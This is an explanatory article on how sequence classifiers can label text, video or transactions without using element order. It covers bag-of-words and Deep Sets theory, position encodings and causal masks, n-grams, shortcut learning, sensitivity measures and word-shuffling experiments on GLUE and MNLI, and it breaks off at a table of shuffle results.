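# When sequence models classify without using order: bag-of-words-like representations and what shuffling the input shows

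## Sequences, whole-sequence labels and representations that ignore order

A sequence is a series of elements in a definite order, such as the words of a review, the frames of a video, the sound samples of a recording or the transactions on a bank account. Many machine-learning systems give a single label to an entire sequence, for example that a review is favourable, that a voice belongs to a certain speaker or that an account shows signs of fraud. This is a whole-sequence label, which some writers call a "global label". Models often assign these labels well while making little or no use of order, and researchers disagree about what that means.

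The model's sequence encoder turns the elements into numbers. It outputs either a single vector (a list of numbers) or one vector for each element. In the second case, a step called pooling combines the vectors into one. Mean pooling averages the vectors, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate. A classifier then maps the resulting vector to a label.

One old method of text classification deliberately ignores word order. It represents a document as a bag of words, which records only which words occur and how often. *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Johnson and Zhang, 2014) uses a toy vocabulary of five words: "don't", "hate", "I", "it" and "love". If each word is a vector with a single 1 in its own position, "I love it" becomes 00100, 00001, 00010. Adding the three vectors gives 00111, the same result as for "it love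 I". A bag can hold any kind of element, such as video frames or sensor readings.

Bag-of-words classifiers can be surprisingly accurate. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, which looks up a vector for each word, averages the vectors and passes the average to a linear classifier. With vectors of only ten numbers, it sorted Yelp reviews into positive and negative with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for a very deep network that could use word order.

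### Permutation invariance and the sum-pooling theorem

A permutation π rearranges the elements of a sequence x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A function f is permutation-invariant if f(πx) = f(x) for every sequence x and every permutation π. A bag of words followed by any classifier has this property by construction.

Trained networks seldom satisfy the equation exactly, so the looser notion is more useful in practice. A model is order-insensitive if f(πx) is equal or close to f(x) for most of the sequences and rearrangements under study. Whether the two count as close can depend on whether we compare labels or scores. For example, rearrangement might lower a classifier's score for "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing its label. The choice of sequences matters too. A model's output may barely change when ordinary reviews are rearranged, but change a lot for sentences written so that their meaning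 depends on word order.

What can a permutation-invariant function look like? Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, gave a general answer:

f(x) = ρ(Σ φ(xᵢ))

Here φ turns each element separately into a number or a vector, and ρ turns the sum of these into the output. Any function of this form is invariant, because addition gives the same total in any order. The theorem also states the converse, which is harder to prove. If the elements come from a countable collection, such as a vocabulary, then every invariant function on sets has this form for some φ and ρ.

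To prove this, we number the possible elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let φ give element number c the value 4⁻ᶜ. Each set then has its own sum, because the base-4 digits of the sum show which elements are present. We can therefore define ρ to map each sum to the value of f on the corresponding set. This construction works for sets, in which nothing occurs twice, but not for bags. If "cat" is number 1 and "dog" is number 2, a bag containing "dog" four times has the same sum as a bag containing "cat" once.

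*On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) describes the repair, which is to give each distinct element its own prime number p and let φ be −log p. The sum is then minus the logarithm of a product of primes. Since every whole number has only one prime factorisation, the product determines which elements are present and how many times each occurs. For example, the survey *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) uses the sentence "the cat chases the dog". With "the" as 2, "cat" as 3, "dog" as 5 and "chases" as 7, the product is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 420. "The dog chases the cat" also gives 420, so no choice of ρ can produce different outputs for the two sentences.

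Packing a whole bag into one number is mathematically valid but unworkable in practice, because neural networks compute continuous functions and the packing is highly discontinuous once elements can lie arbitrarily close together. For elements that vary continuously, Zaheer and colleagues could prove their result only for sets of a fixed size. Wagstaff and colleagues then showed that the pooled vector needs n dimensions to represent every continuous invariant function of n real numbers, and that n are enough. Even taking the maximum of the numbers requires n dimensions.

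When each element is itself a vector of d numbers, the number of dimensions required also grows with d. Syed, Nambiar and Siegel (2026), in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling*, proved that at least d(n − 1) dimensions are necessary, and an earlier construction shows that 2dn + 1 are enough. For 100 video frames of 512 numbers each, the minimum is therefore between 50,688 and 102,401 dimensions, far more than encoders normally use. These are worst-case figures, though. When Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to find the median of a set, the networks reached their best accuracy with fewer dimensions than the set had elements, because they learned to estimate medians for data like the training data rather than to compute them for all data.

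So an order-free representation can still be sophisticated. Both φ and ρ can be deep networks, and ρ can respond to combinations, such as "not" together with "good". Its only limitation is that it cannot distinguish two sequences with the same contents in different orders.

Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur (2015) point out in *Order Matters* that "I like cats" can be turned into a set without any loss if each word carries its index: {(I, 1), (like, 2), (cats, 3)}. Similarly, mean pooling ignores the order of the vectors it averages, but vectors from a deep encoder may already hold traces of their elements' positions. Whether a pooled representation ignores order therefore depends on the layers below the pooling.

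### How models obtain order

Position information is whatever makes a model's computation depend on an element's place in the sequence. In a recurrent network, it comes from processing the elements one at a time and updating a state, hₛ = f(hₛ₋₁, xₛ). The state is f(f(h₀, a), b) after a then b, and f(f(h₀, b), a) after b then a, and these differ for most choices of f.

Recurrent networks can use order, but that is not evidence that a trained one does. If training produces an update that only adds a term to the state for each element, the network computes a bag, a representation that ignores order. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2019), in *In Defense of LSTMs for addressing Multiple Instance Learning Problems*, showed that recurrent networks readily learn labels that do not depend on order. They gave a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, collections of handwritten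 digits in arbitrary order. In one task, a collection was positive if it contained both a 3 and a 6. The LSTM had an error rate of 3.5%, against 27% to 29% for three pooling methods that other researchers had designed for unordered collections.

Convolutional networks capture order locally. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every short window of neighbouring elements, but each position within the window has its own weights, so "I love" and "love I" give different results. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) describes convolution as capturing relative positions within the size of its window. Whether the network keeps order beyond the window depends on the later layers and on the pooling. Max pooling over a whole document records that a phrase occurred but not where. Johnson and Zhang kept some information about position by pooling different sections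 of the document separately, so that the same phrase fed different inputs of the classifier when it appeared in the first half and in the second.

Attention, the central operation of the transformer architecture behind today's large language models, has no such built-in source of order. For each element, an attention layer compares vectors in pairs to derive weights, then uses them to compute a weighted average over the vectors of all the elements. Neither step uses the elements' positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, therefore adds to each element's vector a position encoding, a second vector that depends only on the element's place in the sequence. Encodings made of sine and cosine waves performed almost identically to encodings learned in training. Dufter and colleagues compare more than 30 transformer models, some of which encode absolute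 position and some the distance between elements. Adding "Suddenly" to the start of "the cat chased the dog" shifts every word's absolute position but doesn't change the distance from "cat" to "dog".

An attention model with mean pooling and no position encodings is exactly permutation-invariant, as a few lines of matrix algebra show. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the element vectors, and let P be the matrix that rearranges those rows.

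1. The comparison scores are A = (XQ)(XK)ᵀ, where Q and K are learned matrices. Replacing X by PX turns A into PAPᵀ, which is the same table of scores with its rows and columns rearranged.
2. The softmax function converts each row of scores into weights that sum to one. It treats every row in the same way, so the weights become P softmax(A) Pᵀ.
3. The layer multiplies the weights by PXV, where V is another learned matrix. Since PᵀP is the identity, the result is P softmax(A) XV: the old output, with its rows rearranged.
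4. Everything else in the layer acts on each row separately, so the whole layer T satisfies T(PX) = P T(X). The next layer receives rearranged rows, and the same argument applies to it.
5. Mean pooling averages the rows, and rearranged rows have the same average.

This holds for any number of layers and any learned weights, so training cannot make such a model respond to order.

The property in step 4 is called equivariance, which means that rearranging the input rearranges the output in the same way. Steps 1 to 4 follow the derivation by Dufter and colleagues, who, like many other writers, call this property invariance. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) distinguishes the two terms. An equivariant layer keeps a separate vector for each element, and invariance comes only when something combines those vectors into a single summary. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*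 (Cirrincione, 2026) proves the equivariance result layer by layer and states it for any transformer without a positional signal. That claim is too broad, because the proof works only if every element can attend to every other, which most text-generating models don't allow.

Those models use a causal mask, which lets each element attend only to itself and the elements before it. Rearranging the elements does not rearrange the mask, so step 2 fails. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention is not equivariant. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains the effect with the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). Suppose that a has the value 1, b and c have the value 0, and attention gives equal weight to every element the mask allows.

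| One attention layer | Outputs for (a, b, c) | Mean | Outputs for (b, a, c) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Causal mask | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 11/18 | 0, 1/2, 1/3 | 5/18 |

With the mask, the pooled value depends on which of the two elements came first. The output at the last position is 1/3 for both sequences, because the last element averages over the same three values. Irie concludes that, in general, a one-layer model of this kind needs position encodings but a deeper one does not. In a second layer, the last element averages over the first layer's outputs, which already differ between the two sequences, so its value becomes 11/18 for one and 5/18 for the other.

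Language models do use the causal mask to infer position. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) tested for this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from a frozen representation. The probes found no position information at the first layer but plenty within four layers, and the models depended on it. However, the mask does not fully replace a position encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that when training data favoured particular positions, models with position encodings could learn a preference for either end of the sequence, while models with only a causal mask could learn a preference for the beginning.

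### Bags of n-grams

A bag of n-grams keeps some of the order that a bag of words discards. It records which runs of n neighbouring elements occur in a sequence and how often. "The cat chases the dog" contains the two-word run "cat chases", while "the dog chases the cat" contains "dog chases", so a bag of two-word runs (bigrams) can distinguish these sentences and a bag of words cannot. A bag of bigrams still loses the larger arrangement. For example, the sequences a b a c a and a c a b a have exactly the same bigrams. Longer runs preserve more of the order, and a run as long as the sequence preserves all of it, but long runs are so rare that the same one is unlikely to appear twice in a classifier's data.

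A little information about local word order often improves accuracy considerably. When Joulin and colleagues added bigrams to fastText, its accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 93.8% to 95.7%, level with the very deep network. On the harder task of predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews, it rose from 55.8% to 60.2%, still below the deep network's 63.0%.

The same compromise is possible with images. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, classified photographs from small square patches, keeping the arrangement of pixels inside each patch but ignoring where the patches were in the image. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct category was among the model's top five predictions 87.6% of the time. Whether a model ignores order therefore depends on the scale, since it can ignore how large pieces are arranged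 and still depend heavily on the arrangement within them.

### Shortcuts, and a worked example

A model that ignores order is not necessarily making a mistake, and the concept of a shortcut helps identify when it is. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, where the intended rule would still work. Of the rules that fit the training data, only some also fit new test data from the same source, and fewer still keep working when the data change in ways that should not matter. The intended rule meets all three conditions, while a shortcut meets only the first two.

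Their toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the locations, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the locations changed. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would all have worked on the ordinary test pictures, so no score on those pictures could show which rule the network had learned.

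People decide which rule a model is intended to learn, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Whether ignoring word order is a shortcut therefore depends on the intended rule. A classifier that sorts news stories by topic without using word order takes a shortcut if order sometimes determines the correct topic and the classifier gets those cases wrong, but not if rearranging the words never changes the correct topic.

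Suppose each sequence has 20 events in random order, including one A and one B. The correct label is "yes" if A comes before B, which happens half the time, and "no" otherwise. A marker event occurs in 90% of the "yes" sequences and 10% of the "no" sequences. The other events carry no information about the label. One rule gives the label "yes" whenever the marker is present, and another checks whether A comes before B. We score both rules on these sequences. We then shuffle each sequence at random, keep its original label, and score the rules again. We also score them on the conflict cases, the 10% of intact sequences for which the two rules give different labels.

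| Rule | Intact sequences | Shuffled sequences | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Order of A and B | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Shuffling moves the marker but does not remove it, so the marker rule still scores 90%. The order rule falls to 50%, because A precedes B in half of the shuffled sequences, whatever the original label was. On intact data, no permutation-invariant rule can exceed 90%, whatever its φ and ρ, because the marker is the only clue to the label that does not depend on order. Bigrams help little because A and B are adjacent in only one sequence in ten. A rule that uses their order when they are adjacent and the marker otherwise scores 91%.

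In this example, we know the correct rule in advance. With real data we usually do not, so when a model classifies well and performs almost as well on shuffled input, there are three possible explanations. The label may not depend on order, in which case the model ignores nothing relevant. The model may have learned a shortcut, like the marker rule, and will fail wherever the label depends on order. Or the model may encode order in a way that comparing its performance on intact and shuffled sequences does not reveal.

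## The view that many labels do not depend on order

The simplest of the three explanations is that the label does not depend on order. A reader who finds "goalkeeper", "penalty" and "extra time" in a news story knows it is about football, whatever order the words appear in. On this view, a classifier that ignores order is often using the right rule, and that is enough to explain its good results.

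### When a bag of words loses nothing

Let X be a sequence, B(X) the bag of its elements and Y the label. The label is independent of order, given the contents, if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | B(X))

for every sequence that can occur. Statisticians then call the bag sufficient for the label. The best possible classifier picks the most probable label given what it receives. If the probabilities are the same given the whole sequence as given only the bag, it picks the same label in both cases and makes the same errors. No model can then do better by using the order, however powerful it is. The argument holds for any kind of element, although whether sensor readings or event records meet the condition varies from dataset to dataset.

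Accuracy alone requires even less. Suppose one arrangement of a review's words makes it 90% likely to be favourable and another makes it 70% likely. "Favourable" is the best answer for both, so a bag would give less exact probabilities but no more wrong labels. Where order does change the best answer, the loss in accuracy is

E[maxᵧ P(y | X)] − E[maxᵧ P(y | B(X))]

or the average probability of the best label given the sequence, minus the same average given only the bag. For the sequences with events A and B and a marker, this was 100% − 90%, or ten points.

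A classifier that ignores order also needs less training data. Ten different words can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and an order-free classifier applies what it learns from one order to all the others. There are 1,048,576 sequences of twenty zeros and ones but only 21 bags, one for each possible number of ones. The reduction is smaller for real text, because most rearrangements of a sentence never occur. When training data are scarce, an order-free classifier can be more accurate even if order carries some information, because an order-sensitive one has too few examples to learn to use it.

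### The record in text

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, assumes that the label does not depend on word order. For each label y it computes log P(y) + Σ log P(wᵢ | y), where the wᵢ are the words of the document, and picks the label with the highest total. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and bigrams*, compared it with support vector machines, which look for the linear boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. On sentiment tasks, naive Bayes did better on short snippets and support vector machines on longer documents. A support vector machine given the word scores from naive Bayes did well throughout. According to the project's web page, Stanford NLP's *Baselines and Bigrams*, the methods in at least a couple of other papers from that year did no better on the same datasets than linear classifiers with bigrams.

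Bigrams keep some local order, so these results support the view only in part. Wang and Manning report that adding bigrams consistently improved sentiment classification. In notebook.community's *Some Baselines for Sentiment Analysis*, bigrams raised naive Bayes accuracy from 83.6% to 86.6% on IMDB film reviews, but only from 85.0% to 85.1% on distinguishing posts about atheism from posts about religion.

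*Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* (Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2015) presents the Deep Averaging Network, which ignores word order. It averages the vectors of all the words in a text and passes the average through several layers to classify the text. It classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for a network that followed each sentence's grammatical tree and 88.1% for a convolutional network. On a finer-grained version of the task, one pass through the training data took 136 seconds for the averaging network and 2,452 seconds for the convolutional one.

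Without its extra layers, the averaging network scored only 83.6%. Iyyer and colleagues examined what the layers did by replacing the last word of "the film's performances were awesome" with "cool", "okay", "underwhelming" and "the worst". The averages hardly differed, since only one word had changed, but each layer pushed the negative sentences further from the original. Part of the advantage that researchers had credited to grammar therefore came from depth.

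In a second task, ignoring order made it easier to use extra training data. The models had to name the person, battle or event that a trivia question described. Trained on questions alone, the averaging network answered 71.8% correctly, and a network built on grammatical trees answered 73.7%. When Iyyer and colleagues added sentences from Wikipedia, the averaging network's accuracy rose to 77.1%, but the grammatical network's rose only to 73.9%. They suggest that the grammatical network gained so little because the two sources differ in grammar. Trivia questions often take the form "Identify this British author who...", which Wikipedia almost never uses.

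By 2021 the main alternatives to order-free classifiers were transformers such as BERT, which Google had pretrained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Galke and Scherp (2021), in *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*, compared BERT with a "wide" perceptron that takes in a bag of words and has a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. They also fine-tuned BERT with its position embeddings set to zero, so that it had no information about word order.

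| Dataset | Label | Wide perceptron | BERT | BERT without positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R8 | News topic, 8 classes | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| R52 | News topic, 52 classes | 93.9% | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Forum topic, 20 classes | 83.3% | 87.2% | 81.5% |
| Ohsumed | Disease in a medical abstract, 23 classes | 64.0% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| MR | Sentiment of a film review sentence | 76.7% | 86.6% | 80.4% |

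On news topics the perceptron is nearly as good as BERT, while on sentiment it is ten points behind. Order seems to account for some of that gap, because BERT loses about six points on sentiment without position information (last column). But it loses as much on medical abstracts, and on 20 Newsgroups it falls below the perceptron. Since the perceptron also ignores order, the loss must partly come from removing something BERT had relied on throughout pretraining.

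Galke and Scherp also doubled the training data by adding a shuffled copy of each text with its original label. Accuracy changed by less than one point on every dataset. The shuffled copies therefore did little harm, but BERT also trained on the intact texts and could still have used order to classify them.

These results also illustrate how a model that ignores order can learn from less data. On Ohsumed, which has 3,357 training abstracts, the perceptron scored 64.0%, while an LSTM that Galke and Scherp list for comparison scored 51.1%. The LSTM was slightly ahead on movie sentiment, which has twice as many training texts.

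### Comparisons with newer models

Scherp, Diera and colleagues have extended their 2022 review, *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, to methods published up to May 2026. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scores 98.3% on R8, and the best order-free method scores 97.9%. On movie sentiment, DeBERTa reaches 90.0%, while the best bag-of-words method, a support vector machine with word trigrams, reaches 77.4%. The gap is wider still in recognising 27 emotions in Reddit comments, where DeBERTa scores 56.5 and the perceptron scores 40.1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Scherp and colleagues assume that word order explains why bag-of-words methods do badly on sentiment.

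That is hard to establish from their own figures. On the topics of scientific papers, where order should matter little, the perceptron scores 73.4 and BERT scores 86.2. Pretraining gives a transformer knowledge of words that are rare or missing in the labelled data, which would help even with shuffled text. The support vector machines allow a cleaner comparison because the same method ran with single words and with trigrams. Trigrams added 1.0 point on movie sentiment, 1.9 on medical abstracts and nothing on the other three datasets. Very local order therefore helps a linear classifier little, although a transformer may gain more from order over longer distances.

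*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared naive Bayes with large language models. The naive Bayes classifier counted bigrams as well as words and used TF-IDF weighting, which gives more weight to terms that occur in few documents. Some of the language models were fine-tuned on the same labelled examples as naive Bayes, and others worked zero-shot, from instructions alone.

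| Task | Naive Bayes | DistilBERT, fine-tuned | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3.6-27B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 89.1% | 90.6% | 93.3% | 89.0% |
| Forum topics (20 Newsgroups) | 71.2% | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.8% |
| Product review sentiment (Amazon) | 88.2% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 97.8% |

Naive Bayes matched the zero-shot model on both topic tasks, and larger models did not change this. Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored 87.0% on AG News. Naive Bayes classified a news story in 0.03 milliseconds, while the zero-shot model took over 13 seconds.

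However, naive Bayes was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the zero-shot models on none, so these comparisons partly measure the benefit of labels. The same applies to a test on financial news sentiment, where naive Bayes scored 81.7% and the zero-shot approach 73.0%. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same examples as naive Bayes. It scores four to five points higher than naive Bayes on topics and nine points higher on sentiment.

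Pretraining also weakens the argument that ignoring order reduces the need for labelled data. On AG News and the Amazon reviews, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, overtook naive Bayes with about 250 labelled examples. A pretrained model has already learned much about language from unlabelled text, so it does not have to learn from the labels how to use order. On 20 Newsgroups, however, naive Bayes stayed ahead at every training set size.

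Results on more specialised tasks are similar. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of classifiers for unsafe Polish text, logistic regression on short runs of words and characters scored 0.868, against 0.911 for a fine-tuned transformer, and the study describes the task as "largely lexical". On text from another source, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports that BERT beat the TF-IDF classifiers at detecting sensitive documents, but the related model RoBERTa scored slightly below the best of them. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier study in which TF-IDF with logistic regression outperformed several BERT-type models, but notes that linear models do worse when examples are few or class sizes are very unequal.

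Photographs can also be classified without using the arrangement of their parts. Brendel and Bethge's network BagNet does this by using patches of a photograph without their positions. They also tested VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, on photographs scrambled to keep local textures but not overall shapes. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. But some of the clues that BagNet used were poor. It often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

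### Sensitivity: how many changes would flip the label

Why do bags do well on some labels and badly on others? Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, propose an answer based on how easily the label changes. They start from functions that take a string of bits, each −1 or +1, and output −1 or +1. The sensitivity of f at x is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time:

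s(f, x) = Σᵢ 1[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)]

Here 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On three bits, majority outputs whichever value occurs more often. At (+1, +1, −1), flipping either +1 changes the majority, but flipping the −1 does not, so the sensitivity is 2. At (+1, +1, +1), no single flip changes the majority, so the sensitivity is 0. Parity multiplies the bits, so it outputs +1 if the number of −1s is even. Every flip changes the output, so parity has sensitivity 3 at every input, the highest possible for three bits.

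| Function of three bits | Sensitivity when all bits agree (2 inputs) | Sensitivity otherwise (6 inputs) | Average | Depends on order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Majority | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |

Language needs two changes to this definition. Words have many alternatives, only some of which are plausible in a given place, so Hahn and colleagues replace the flip with a variance. For a set of positions P, they keep everything outside P fixed, draw likely replacements for the words in P and measure how much the output varies:

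s(f, x, P) = Var(f(X) | X agrees with x outside P)

In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the likely replacements for "gorgeous" are all positive, such as "charming" and "stylish", so the sentiment stays positive and its variance is 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", "funny" could as easily have been "bleak" or "honest", so the variance is 0.58.

The other change allows for phrases. No single adjective in the first review can plausibly turn negative while the others remain, but the whole phrase "gorgeous, witty, seductive" can. Block sensitivity therefore divides the sequence into non-overlapping sets of positions, adds up their variances and takes the division with the highest total:

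bs(f, x) = max over divisions P₁, ..., Pₘ of Σⱼ s(f, x, Pⱼ)

This comes to 0.93 for the "gorgeous" review and 1.88 for the "painfully funny" one, where any one of three separate changes could reverse the sentiment.

Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 language tasks. A language model proposed the replacements, and a model known to do the task well labelled the results. Judging the sentiment of film and customer reviews scored low, as did telling subjective sentences from objective ones and spotting duplicate questions. Three tasks that call for reasoning scored highest: deciding whether one text implies another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple implies the statement "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". Any of five separate changes, such as replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the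 statement, could break the implication.

On tasks with higher sensitivity scores, simpler models also improved less on always guessing the most common label. The correlation was −0.71 for a classifier on averaged word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM without pretraining, but close to zero for the pretrained RoBERTa. The scores depend on the models used to estimate them, but scores based on human labels of the altered texts correlated with the automatic ones at 0.85 for a sentiment task and 0.91 for an implication task.

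These findings support the view that many labels do not depend on order. A typical review contains several clues that indicate the same label, so a classifier can miss how some of them fit together and still be right. Neural networks, including transformers, also tend to learn low-sensitivity functions more readily than high-sensitivity ones.

### Why low sensitivity is not the same as order-insensitivity

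We cannot infer from a label's sensitivity whether it depends on order, as the three-bit functions show. Parity has the highest sensitivity, yet it can be computed from a bag because it depends only on the number of −1s. "The first bit" cannot be computed from a bag, even though it has the lowest average sensitivity in the table.

One task that Hahn and colleagues measured, giving the part of speech of the word in the middle of a sentence, is close to the first-bit function. Its sensitivity was about as low as that of sentiment classification, since usually only a change to that word or its surroundings matters. But rearranging the sentence puts a different word in the middle, and a bag of words does not record which word was in the middle.

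Hahn and colleagues also prove a bound on block sensitivity that seems at first to contradict the parity example. It applies to models that turn each run of k neighbouring elements into a vector, average the vectors and apply a function h to the average. Averaged word vectors are the case k = 1. If no vector is longer than C, and h changes by at most L times the change in its input, then

bs(f, x) ≤ 2L²C²k²

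whatever the length of the sequence. The reason is that each element contributes only a small share of the average, so changing a few of them cannot move the output far. But parity is a function of the average, so how can its sensitivity grow with the length n? Flipping one bit moves the average by only 2/n and must move the output by 2. The function h must therefore have a slope of at least n, and with L = n and C = 1 the bound becomes 2n², well above parity's actual sensitivity of n. Averaging can represent parity, but only with an h so steep that a network would find it very hard to learn.

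The bound limits how sharply a model can react to small changes. The proof lets the model compute its vectors differently at each position, so the bound also covers models that use order and does not distinguish them from order-free models. High sensitivity is not evidence that order matters either. Replacing one name with another broke the implication between the two texts about Steve Jobs, even though the word order stayed the same.

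### Negation and role reversal

Negation is the usual objection to sentiment classifiers that ignore word order. Iyyer and colleagues found that their averaging network had learned to treat "not" as a strongly negative word, which works for "this movie was not good" but gives the wrong answer for "the movie was not bad". They collected 92 sentences that contained both a negation and "but". On the positive sentences in this set, the averaging network was right 37.5% of the time, and a network that used grammatical trees was right 41.7% of the time. The tree-based network also got "the movie was not bad" wrong, so access to word order was not enough to handle negation.

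Interpreting "not bad" does not strictly require word order, since an order-free model can respond to the two words in combination. But such a model cannot distinguish "the film was good, not bad" from "the film was bad, not good", which have opposite meanings but contain the same words.

Role reversal causes the same problem. "The customer sued the bank" and "the bank sued the customer" have the same topic, so a classifier of news topics can treat them alike. If the label is who brought the case, a bag of words cannot distinguish them. The same happens in grammar, where "the author that the senators liked hurt" should continue with "himself" and "the senators that the author liked hurt" with "themselves". Two of the tasks that Hahn and colleagues examined require this kind of choice between singular and plural, and they deduced from the design of the tasks that averaged word vectors must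 score at chance.

The effect of such cases on accuracy depends on how common they are. Suppose that 4% of a dataset consists of reversible sentences, that both versions of each are equally frequent and have opposite labels, and that word order adds no information about the labels of the other sentences. An order-free classifier can only guess on the reversible sentences and gets half of them right, so its best possible accuracy is only two percentage points below that of a model that uses order perfectly.

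## The view that models take a shortcut and miss the structure

A classifier that ignores word order can score within two points of a perfect one and still be unable to tell who sued whom. Some researchers argue that a system that gives the same answer for a sentence and a scrambled version of it cannot be using syntax, the rules by which the arrangement of words determines a sentence's meaning. They conclude that the system's score overstates how much it understands if people treat the benchmark as a measure of language understanding.

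Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, make the argument for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They adopt the view from formal semantics that understanding a sentence means knowing what the world would have to be like for it to be true. On this view, a thoroughly scrambled sentence describes no state of the world, so it cannot imply anything. A model that relied on sentence structure should therefore label every scrambled pair "neutral" or, if its attempt to interpret the words failed, spread its answers evenly over the three labels. Only a model that works like a bag of words should keep giving the original label.

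The question mattered because models seemed to outperform people. In July 2019, RoBERTa passed the human baseline on GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, and 13 more methods passed it over the next 18 months.

### Shuffling the test sentences

In 2020 and 2021 several groups gave models of this kind a test-time shuffle, training them on intact sentences and testing them on rearranged ones. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the more compact ALBERT on each of the six GLUE tasks that have two possible labels. From the development data they kept only examples that the model classified correctly and in which the text to be shuffled was a single sentence of more than three words. They then dropped examples from the larger class until both classes were the same size. Every model therefore started at 100% accuracy, and chance was 50%.

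They shuffled one sentence in each example and left the second text, if there was one, unchanged. When they shuffled single words, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" They also shuffled runs of two and three words, which keeps more of the local order. In another test they swapped two nouns, which left the sentence largely grammatical but often changed its meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions that stayed the same, averaged over the three models.

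| Task | Question | Single words shuffled | Three-word runs shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does the passage imply the statement? | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Are the two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Do the two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
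| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

On every task except CoLA, between 75% and 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same when single words were shuffled. On CoLA, the models labeled nearly all the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, as a good grammar checker should. The CoLA figure is much lower because that label matched the original one in only half the cases. The same pretrained models can therefore detect scrambled text when fine-tuned to do so, so their insensitivity to word order on the other tasks is not a limit of the architecture.

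Because guessing already gives 50%, Pham and colleagues also computed a sensitivity score,

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

where p is the accuracy on shuffled examples and b is chance. It is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if it reduces the model to guessing. CoLA scores 0.99 and QNLI 0.21. RTE scores 0.49, which means that its models lost about half their advantage over guessing, although three quarters of their answers stayed the same.

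Sinha and colleagues shuffled both texts of each pair 100 times, each time leaving no word in its original place. They trained their models on MNLI, a large entailment dataset, and measured how often the models still gave the correct label for the original pair. The table compares their results for the large version of RoBERTa with what two simple strategies would give. One guesses at random, and the other uses only the bag of words and is as accurate as RoBERTa on intact text.

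| Measure | RoBERTa | Random guessing | Strict bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 90.6% | 33% | 90.6% |
| Pairs with at least one shuffle labelled correctly | 98.7% | almost 100% | 90.6% |
| Pairs with more than a third of shuffles labelled correctly | 79.4% | about 50% | 90.6% |
| Correct shuffles, for pairs first labelled correctly | 70.7% | 33% | 100% |
| Correct shuffles, for wrongly labelled pairs that a shuffle put right | 38.3% | 33% | none |

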